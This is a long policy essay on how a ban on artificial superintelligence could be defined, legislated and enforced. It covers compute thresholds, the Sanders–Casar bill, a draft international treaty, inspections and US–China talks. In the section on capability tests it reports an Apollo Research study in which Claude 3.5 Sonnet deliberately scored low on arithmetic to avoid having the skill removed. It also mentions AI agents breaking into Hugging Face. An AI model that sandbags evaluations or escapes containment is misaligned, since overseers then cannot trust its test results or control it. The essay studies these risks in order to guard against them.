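Drug law suggests some ways around the difficulty that Fred Cate raised with his comparison to a ban on drugs that are "too strong". The federal Controlled Substances Act of 1970 names particular substances, and a laboratory can test whether a powder contains one of them. Chemists responded by altering the molecules so that their products were no longer on the list, and in 1986 Congress extended the law to chemicals "substantially similar" to the listed ones. Federal law also restricts ingredients. Since 2006, anyone buying cold medicine with pseudoephedrine, which people can turn into methamphetamine, has had to show identification and accept a daily limit.

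An ASI ban could combine the methods used in drug laws by listing forbidden abilities, adding a broader rule against close imitations, and limiting compute, the main ingredient. An important difference is that a chemist can examine a dangerous drug without much risk, but a person who tests an ASI may be unable to contain it.

Until recently, few people had worked on how to draft a ban. *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, describes asking five to ten people that question. Some of them knew about policy, but none had thought about the question before.

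Some campaigners define the forbidden system by its possible outcome, for instance as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, also on LessWrong, criticises this approach. If the only test is whether a system causes extinction, the law can be applied only after extinction, when no court will be left to enforce it. The essay recommends that legislators forbid concrete earlier steps and define them clearly, as nuclear treaties do. It also recommends strict liability, which makes a company responsible for breaking the rule even if it did not intend to and took reasonable care.

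This criticism is decisive against a law that applies only after a disaster, but less so against a ban on systems that could cause one, because governments often act on risk. A city can close a building that might collapse, for example. But engineers broadly agree on how to assess a building, whereas AI researchers disagree enormously about the chance of extinction. The ban might therefore cover every frontier model if a judge believed Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, or none if the judge trusted the sceptics.

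Readers of *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome* mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about what follows from it. One suggested paying legal experts to work out a viable ban with alignment researchers. Another replied that a campaign slogan doesn't need to contain the whole statute. People called the 1994 federal gun law an assault weapons ban, for example, but its text specified details such as magazines that hold more than 10 rounds. The lawyer didn't object to simple campaigns but wanted legislators to have something precise to enact.

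The gun law also shows that precise definitions can be evaded. It identified many forbidden rifles by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and sold nearly the same rifles. The lawyer recognises this from corporate tax, where companies go right up to the line between avoidance and evasion. An AI developer could likewise train a model just below a limit. Another reader therefore argued for setting the limit well below the point of danger, since setting it too high could lead to extinction. That seems right, but the law would then forbid some harmless systems. A reader who opposes an AGI ban argued that because such evasion is hard to stop, people should work on making AI safe by technical means instead.

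### Defining ASI by tested capability

A law could instead forbid systems that pass particular tests, such as carrying out a month of AI research without help or copying themselves to another company's computers. Such a law would come closest to targeting what people fear. It would also allow a large model that could only translate documents, which a limit on compute might forbid.

The companies already use a version of this approach. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and says none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. Each company wrote its own tests and decides whether its model has passed, so a ban would need an outside examiner.

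If a model is first tested after training, the company may already have built a superintelligence, so the law would have to require tests during training and make the company stop if the model came too close to that level. Officials would have to test for abilities that appear well before superintelligence does, and nobody knows how much warning any particular test would give.

A capable system might also hide what it can do. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems. The model could read a document warning that the developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50 percent. Its accuracy was 34 percent, compared with 99 percent when the document rewarded good results. The situation was artificial, but a law banning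 systems that pass a test would create the same incentive to do badly. Testers can look for this behaviour, but they can't be sure of catching it in a system smarter than they are.

### Defining ASI by compute, and how the limit erodes

Officials could apply a compute limit before training begins by requiring a permit, because the company has to reserve the chips and knows roughly how many operations it will run. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

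If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a system that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. Suppose lawmakers forbid training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, because some dangerous ability first appears at that size. With a threefold improvement every year, the same ability takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, three years later. With a sixfold improvement it takes about 4.6 × 10^23. Both runs would be legal.

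Lawmakers could allow for this by setting the limit ten times lower, at 10^25. The margin lasts until g^t reaches 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

The table shows how long that would be. It also shows how many chips a developer would need to produce the same ability in a 90-day run three years from now, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in training.

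| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 3 years | Chips needed for 90 days | How long a limit of 10^25 would work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | Indefinitely |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,500 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 1.3 years |

An inspector could hardly miss 32,000 of these chips, which need tens of megawatts of power, but 150 would fit in a rented room. So erosion makes violations harder to detect as well as making the limit less relevant.

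Estimates of g are uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which implies a yearly gain of 2.8 times. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times. The tests measured how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to their ability at research or hacking. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the gain had reached about four times a year. A sixfold gain is above both estimates, but it is a sensible case to plan for if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

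Efficiency gains may also erode a limit on training runs more slowly under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements measured in small models accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern continues, developers confined to small runs would benefit less from new methods than the average figures suggest, and would have fewer chances to discover which ones work at large scale.

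A regulator could keep lowering the limit, and the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10^25 operations. But if that threshold fell to a third of its value each year, after three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^23, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Universities and small companies would then need permission to train models that nobody considers dangerous. Compute therefore works better as a trigger for inspection than as the whole definition of what is banned. A regulator could require a permit for any large run, then use capability tests to decide whether it may continue.

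### Who would be liable, and for what

The choice of definition also affects whether prosecutors could punish anyone. The lawyer on LessWrong wants strict liability, which legislators could probably impose through fines or the loss of a licence, but prison is more difficult. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man facing up to ten years in prison for owning an unregistered machine gun said he did not know his rifle could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, because courts presume that Congress does not mean to imprison people who are unaware of the facts that make their conduct illegal.

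Congress can override that presumption by saying so clearly. If it did not, an executive accused of building an ASI could say that the company had expected an ordinary model. Prosecutors would have trouble disproving this when experts disagree about the threshold for ASI. They would have a much easier case against someone who ordered a training run of 10^26 operations without a permit, since the order would show that the person knew the run's size.

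Fines alone may not deter a frontier developer. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI systems, which his bill defines by the compute used to train them. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, 400 times the maximum in Bloomington. That minimum comes to $365 million a year, which a company could still accept for a technology it expected to be worth trillions, so a court order to stop the training would matter more than the fines.

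The law also has to apply to the people who make the decisions. One reader of the LessWrong essay observed that a company can officially forbid a practice, reward employees for it, and then blame them. A ban could prevent this by making executives personally responsible for approving large training runs. It could also require cloud companies to check who rents their chips, because a small start-up may not own any.

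A ban that applies to any "person" who builds superintelligence might not cover a government laboratory. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court relied on a long-standing presumption that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. If Congress wanted to stop the military from building superintelligence, it should name federal agencies in the ban.

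### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill by Sanders and Casar addresses most of these elements. They announced its introduction on 23 September in a release that links to the bill's text, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) both date the introduction to 3 September, but the bill was only announced that day. The 3 September press release from Sanders's office calls the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the full text was not yet out.

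The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also changed their description of what they would forbid. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the start of the month, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. In the release of 23 September, a superintelligence has to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

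A system that merely matched people would be an AGI, so the summary's definition would forbid AGI while the later wording would permit it. A court would apply the text of the bill rather than a press release, but the sponsors will need to settle on one meaning if they want colleagues to know what they are voting for. Without the phrase about modification, a developer could stop one short training run away from the forbidden system and claim to have obeyed the law.

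Both halves of the definition depend on capability. The second avoids part of the lawyer's objection, because a system can be capable of overthrowing a government before it tries. But no examiner could test that ability directly. Under the plan in the summary, a new federal department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Once such a system exists, it might be able to stop officials from destroying every copy of it.

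The pause on other advanced AI would therefore provide much of the protection, since officials could enforce its compute threshold before a dangerous system existed. Landes puts this threshold at 10^25 operations, but that figure does not appear in the sponsors' summary or press releases. A limit at that level would also affect many ordinary products. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025.

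Casar has said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the September release, he describes halting AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". This is a sensible point to intervene because it comes before the runaway progress Rollo fears. But developers already use AI for much of their programming, so regulators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

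The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The Los Angeles Times reports that companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The department would have scientific advisers and monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use.

This arrangement gives the president great influence. According to Common Dreams, Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence". A president with that view could appoint a secretary who wrote weak rules and ended the pause quickly, while one who wanted a longer pause could delay setting up the department. Congress could reduce both risks by writing minimum safety standards into the law.

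Under the bill, a person could go to prison for up to 20 years for violating the ban or the pause, or for attempting to get around them. Because the bill punishes attempts, prosecutors would not have to wait for a finished ASI. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that forces it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The sponsors' own summary compares the penalties with those for nuclear weapons, though Landes attributes that comparison to press coverage. The threat of dissolution would do little to deter a Chinese developer that has no American company.

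The bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to cover developers abroad. Congress can instruct the president to seek an agreement but cannot make another country sign.

| Element | Bloomington ordinance | Sanders–Casar bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Improves itself autonomously and can vastly outperform any human | Exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
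| Research and training | Not covered | Bans development of ASI and pauses other advanced AI |
| Internal deployment | Covered only inside the city, if at all | Banned for ASI |
| Release | Banned in the city | Banned for ASI; other advanced systems need approval |
| Inputs | None | Compute threshold for the pause; export controls as a policy goal |
| Persons bound | Developers and deployers | Any "person or entity" |
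| Penalties | Up to $2,500 a day | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies |
| Enforcement | At the city's complete discretion | A new federal department |
| Territory | Bloomington | The United States, with diplomacy abroad |
| Condition for lifting | Can expire if Indiana passes a qualifying law | ASI ban permanent; pause ends once rules and reviews are in place |
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | In committee |

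The federal bill is unlikely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse with it. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce theirs in the new Congress, where supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto.

### When to lift a ban

The best-known proposal for when a ban should end is in the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The June resolution published by the City of Bloomington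 cites the statement among its reasons for concern.

The two conditions guard against different mistakes, and requiring both gives scientists and the public each a veto. Scientists might become confident that a company could control an ASI while the public still objected to giving one company so much power. Or the public might be eager for the medicines an ASI could invent while most scientists still thought it would escape.

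Somebody would have to decide when scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.), a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. That is plainly not a consensus on safety, but it is harder to say what would count as one. A law could, for example, require nine in ten independent experts to put the risk below one in a thousand. It would then need a fair way to choose the experts, since many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies that build it.

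The experts would also need evidence. Drug regulators let companies test a new medicine on a few volunteers before larger trials, because a bad reaction in one volunteer does not endanger everyone else. The first test of an ASI might endanger people outside the test. Researchers would have to show that their control methods worked on weaker systems and explain why they should keep working on a much stronger one. If nobody can explain this, the ban would become permanent. People who think ASI could save millions of lives would regard that as a serious loss, while supporters of the ban would consider it the correct result.

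Public support is easier to measure but can change quickly. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. A bare majority in one poll would be a weak basis for an irreversible decision. A referendum or repeated votes in a legislature would be more convincing, though Rollo's original demand for 95 percent of eligible voters would have been almost impossible to meet on any subject.

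The condition in the Bloomington Common Council's June resolution is a guarantee against extinction, but the council's web page still gives the one from the withdrawn 2023 draft, a guarantee of alignment. An AI that made people miserable without killing them might meet the first condition but would fail the second. No engineer can guarantee how a complex machine will behave, so a legislature that wanted a condition somebody could meet would have to state how much risk it would accept.

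No condition on lifting a ban could bind a later Congress. Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban in the Sanders–Casar bill by passing another ordinary law, whatever scientists thought at the time. A ban could also lose its effect without any vote if officials left a compute limit unchanged while training came to need less compute. Congress could guard against this by requiring the regulator to review the limit every year and publish its reasons for keeping or changing it.

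## The case for an international agreement

Even if Congress permanently banned ASI, developers in other countries could carry on, so the argument against Bloomington's ordinance also applies, less strongly, to a national ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If China stopped too, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The paper concludes that a halt has to cover every country. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect an ASI built with current methods to kill everyone.

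### What the United States could achieve alone

Six months fits the earlier estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months. The six-month figure depends on Chinese developers keeping their pace after catching up, but the United States could slow them by limiting their supply of chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that at the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

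If the United States cut off both sources, about 40 percent of the total, and Chinese progress slowed in proportion after the six months of catching up, an ASI that was two years away would arrive 22 months late. Progress would probably slow less, because developers would use their remaining chips more carefully. The United States can also restrict chips without a ban, and it tightened its rules in November 2026. But chip controls alone hold back only the followers, so they do little to delay the first ASI.

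A ban might also give the United States more credibility when it asked others to stop. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and in 1972 dozens of countries, including the Soviet Union, signed a convention banning them. His example is encouraging, but American generals had little use for those weapons, so Nixon gave up less than a country would by abandoning its lead in AI. Mikhail Gorbachev had less success when he halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

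Opponents of a ban fear that it would give China the lead. "We must stay ahead," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Trump said the same day that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for all AI, "super intelligence" (SI). If people can control an ASI, the country that builds it first might gain an enormous military and economic advantage, and an American government would have good reason to fear a Chinese victory. If nobody can control it, building it first would bring no such advantage. A short pause would also use up only part of an American lead. If American developers were six months ahead, they could stop for three months, see whether China responded, and resume with about half their lead.

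### Two kinds of race

Whether China would respond depends partly on how its leaders rank the possible outcomes. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. Higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China races |
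| --- | --- | --- |
| The US restrains itself | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| The US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model of the race to superintelligence, the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back, and outcomes are scored from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by holding back. A promise to stop doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

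In an assurance game, each country prefers restraint if the other restrains itself:

| Assurance game | China restrains itself | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| The US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worth only 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint. But a country that expects the other to race will still race, so two governments that both want to stop can end up racing out of fear. Let q be the probability, as the United States sees it, that China will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 3q to the United States and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so restraint is the better choice if q is more than one half. In this game, inspections can be enough to end the race, because they give each side reason to believe that the other is restraining itself.

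Leaders' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are playing. Suppose that building ASI alone would be worth G more to a country than joint restraint, that a catastrophe would cost it X, and that the chance of catastrophe is p. Compared with joint restraint, racing alone is worth

(1 − p)G − pX

which is negative when p is greater than G / (G + X). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is 10 percent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and they expect leaders who understood the danger to want an agreement. A leader who put the chance at 1 percent would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump seems closer to that view. He called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

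Penalties can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If inspectors have a chance d of catching a country that races alone, and other countries then impose a penalty F, racing is worth 3 − dF, which is less than the 2 from joint restraint when F exceeds 1/d. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.25 if the chance of detection is 80 percent, and 5 if it is 20 percent. Inspectors must also catch the violation before the ASI exists, because afterwards other countries may be unable to punish the violator.

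### Promises that depend on others

AI companies face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the mood after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request was that the American government support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted those tools in case a slowdown became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They did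 not promise to slow down themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

If these companies would slow down if their rivals did, they are in an assurance game, despite the Axios headline. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also endorse the letter, because it gains when its rivals slow down. A company would give better evidence that it is willing to slow down too by paying for the tools or letting outsiders check its training runs.

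Dario Amodei went a little further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). ANI's report on the essay lists three proposals: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised OpenAI would match this, but Amodei did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

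In February Anthropic had given up a promise of that kind, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). A pause by a company with a lead of a few weeks would achieve little, but if every developer follows this rule and the leaders are close together, none of them will pause.

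### A draft treaty

An agreement could solve this problem by making everyone stop on the same day. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of one that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is more detailed.

The draft agreement would forbid all members from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build ASI, without requiring proof of the developer's intent or the finished system's abilities.

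The limits depend on compute. The last column of the table shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster permitted without monitoring, if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Operations in a training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
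| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | 18 days to 5 years |
| More than 10^24 | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 operations. The limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Existing models would remain in use, and the draft's supporters want exceptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

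Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Members would also have to restrict research into better training methods, because efficiency gains would otherwise make the compute limits less effective. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no way to stop superintelligence without it.

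The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. The council could take new initiatives only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Countries that refused to join could not have AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

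Such an agreement could not usefully begin until both the United States and China had joined, but how many other countries should have to join first is harder to decide. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by three named governments and 40 others, and it took effect in 1970, two years after it opened for signature. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect. A long list of required countries protects members from restricting themselves while others do not, but it lets any country on the list block the agreement.

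Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would be a particular difficulty, because Beijing claims the island and would object to its joining as a state.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions later.

### How inspectors would check

The inspectors' main advantage is that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. They would first have to find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, informants and intelligence agencies. This would be a large job, since Epoch AI's public map misses more than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Inspectors could reach chips rented abroad if the host country agreed, because those chips are in known buildings, but smuggled chips are harder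 to find.

Next, inspectors would have to determine what the chips were doing. This is difficult because a chip answering users' questions can look much like one training a new model. The draft would give inspectors continuous physical access until engineers had built tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. Governments have accepted similar arrangements before. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored a factory gate in Utah for 13 years, while Americans did the same in the Russian city of Votkinsk.

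A violator could spread the work over many small clusters. Twenty hidden clusters of 16 chips each, together worth about $10 million at 2025 prices, could perform 10^24 operations in three months if slow connections between them did not hold them back. A run of 10^26 operations, closer to today's frontier, would take 2,000 such clusters, and somebody would probably notice. Members could therefore detect a secret copy of a frontier project much more easily than a small breach of the treaty. This is reassuring only while small breaches are harmless, and better training methods would make them more dangerous every year.

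Research would be the hardest activity to monitor, because people can develop new ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to forbidden research. Inspectors could interview them and protect those who reported violations. This might work in a country with a free press, but a Chinese scientist who informed on a state laboratory would take an enormous risk, and an American in a classified programme could go to prison.

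Inspectors also need permission to enter suspicious sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member's site, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop it. No member had made such a demand by the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022. In the MIRI draft, the agreement's own council approves these inspections, and its consensus rule would apparently let China or the United States block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on their own spies and satellites.

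A country could also expel the inspectors and start training openly. A site with as much power as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, could run about 700,000 H100-class chips and complete 10^26 operations in roughly four days. Building an ASI would presumably take many experiments and much longer runs, but other countries might have only weeks to react. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the world's AI chips, which could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI.

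A newer proposal is meant to provide both. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a working paper from October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere. For about ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only "inference-only" chips, which run finished models but lack operations needed for training. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that even a large number of these chips could not train a new model efficiently. A country that expelled its inspectors would therefore gain little from new data centres. Existing chips would remain dangerous until they wore out, so inspectors would have to monitor them until then.

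### Middle powers and sabotage

If the United States and China will not start an international agreement, other countries could try. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of countries too weak to win the race to superintelligence themselves. These countries would ban superintelligence at home, check on one another, and use trade restrictions to press larger powers to join.

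A few of these countries have leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. But the coalition would take years to run down the world's existing stock of chips, and its members would have to confront the United States, on which many of them depend for defence. They might do better by threatening to shut developers out of their markets, though by the earlier calculation those markets would have to account for more than half of a developer's sales to deter one that expected ASI to double the value of its business.

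In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. They argue that any country trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The name is based on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

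Sabotage requires neither trust nor a treaty, so it is useful when diplomacy fails, but it is a dangerous basis for lasting restraint. A rival would have to judge from outside when a project was about to succeed. It might start a war over an ordinary model, or strike after the ASI had already been copied elsewhere. An attack on New Carlisle or Memphis would be an attack on American soil. The threat of sabotage discourages one country from pulling far ahead, but it might not stop two countries that advanced side by side, because each would be afraid to strike the other.

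A treaty might still need such threats to deter cheating. The MIRI draft would allow members to disrupt a forbidden project but would define violations in advance, which should make a mistaken attack less likely.

### How far governments have gone

The United States and China began higher-level talks on AI risks in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, in which the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". Beijing later said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The American name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about ASI.

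The incident channel could be useful after a case like the Medicare breach. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

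Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would cover human control, the incident channel and ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed never to let AI take major military actions without a human involved. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

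A human veto over weapons would not limit how capable AI becomes, and it goes only slightly further than an earlier promise. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would check the new commitment.

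Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. By early December neither government appeared to have proposed a limit on training. The two leaders were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Florida.

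The United Nations has gone no further. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders unveiled his bill. The chief executives urged the UN to act, according to the headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. World leaders also called that week for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed those calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical solutions.

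On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent, credible oversight", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The organisers wanted shared principles that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed something more forceful, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Restricting market access in this way resembles the economic pressure in the middle-power proposal,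 but the principles do not ban ASI.

### Cheating and concentrated power

The biological weapons convention that followed Nixon's decision had no inspections, and it shows how badly an agreement can fail without them. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Western governments learned the full scale only after defectors described it. A secret ASI project that broke an international agreement could do far more harm, and the countries that complied would have given up their own chance to build an ASI first.

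An agreement can still be worth having even if cheating is possible. A secret project with a tenth of an open industry's chips that could not hire openly or share its results would probably take much longer to build an ASI, and members would gain that time. The danger grows as the agreement ages, because the honest countries fall further behind any secret project and the compute needed for an ASI may shrink. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a possible secret project and abandoning the agreement to build an ASI themselves.

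The draft also gives two governments, one of them a dictatorship, a great deal of power over everyone else's use of computers. Member states would track chips, monitor training and question researchers, and an unscrupulous government could use the same methods against dissidents. Scher and colleagues reply that, without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling the first ASI. Guterres has a similar worry about companies, and told reporters that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

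That reply is persuasive if ASI is close, but if ASI is decades away, the agreement would create surveillance powers long before anyone needed them. Members could reduce the risk by limiting inspections to large clusters, publishing the results and adding other countries to the council, though every new member with a veto would slow decisions.

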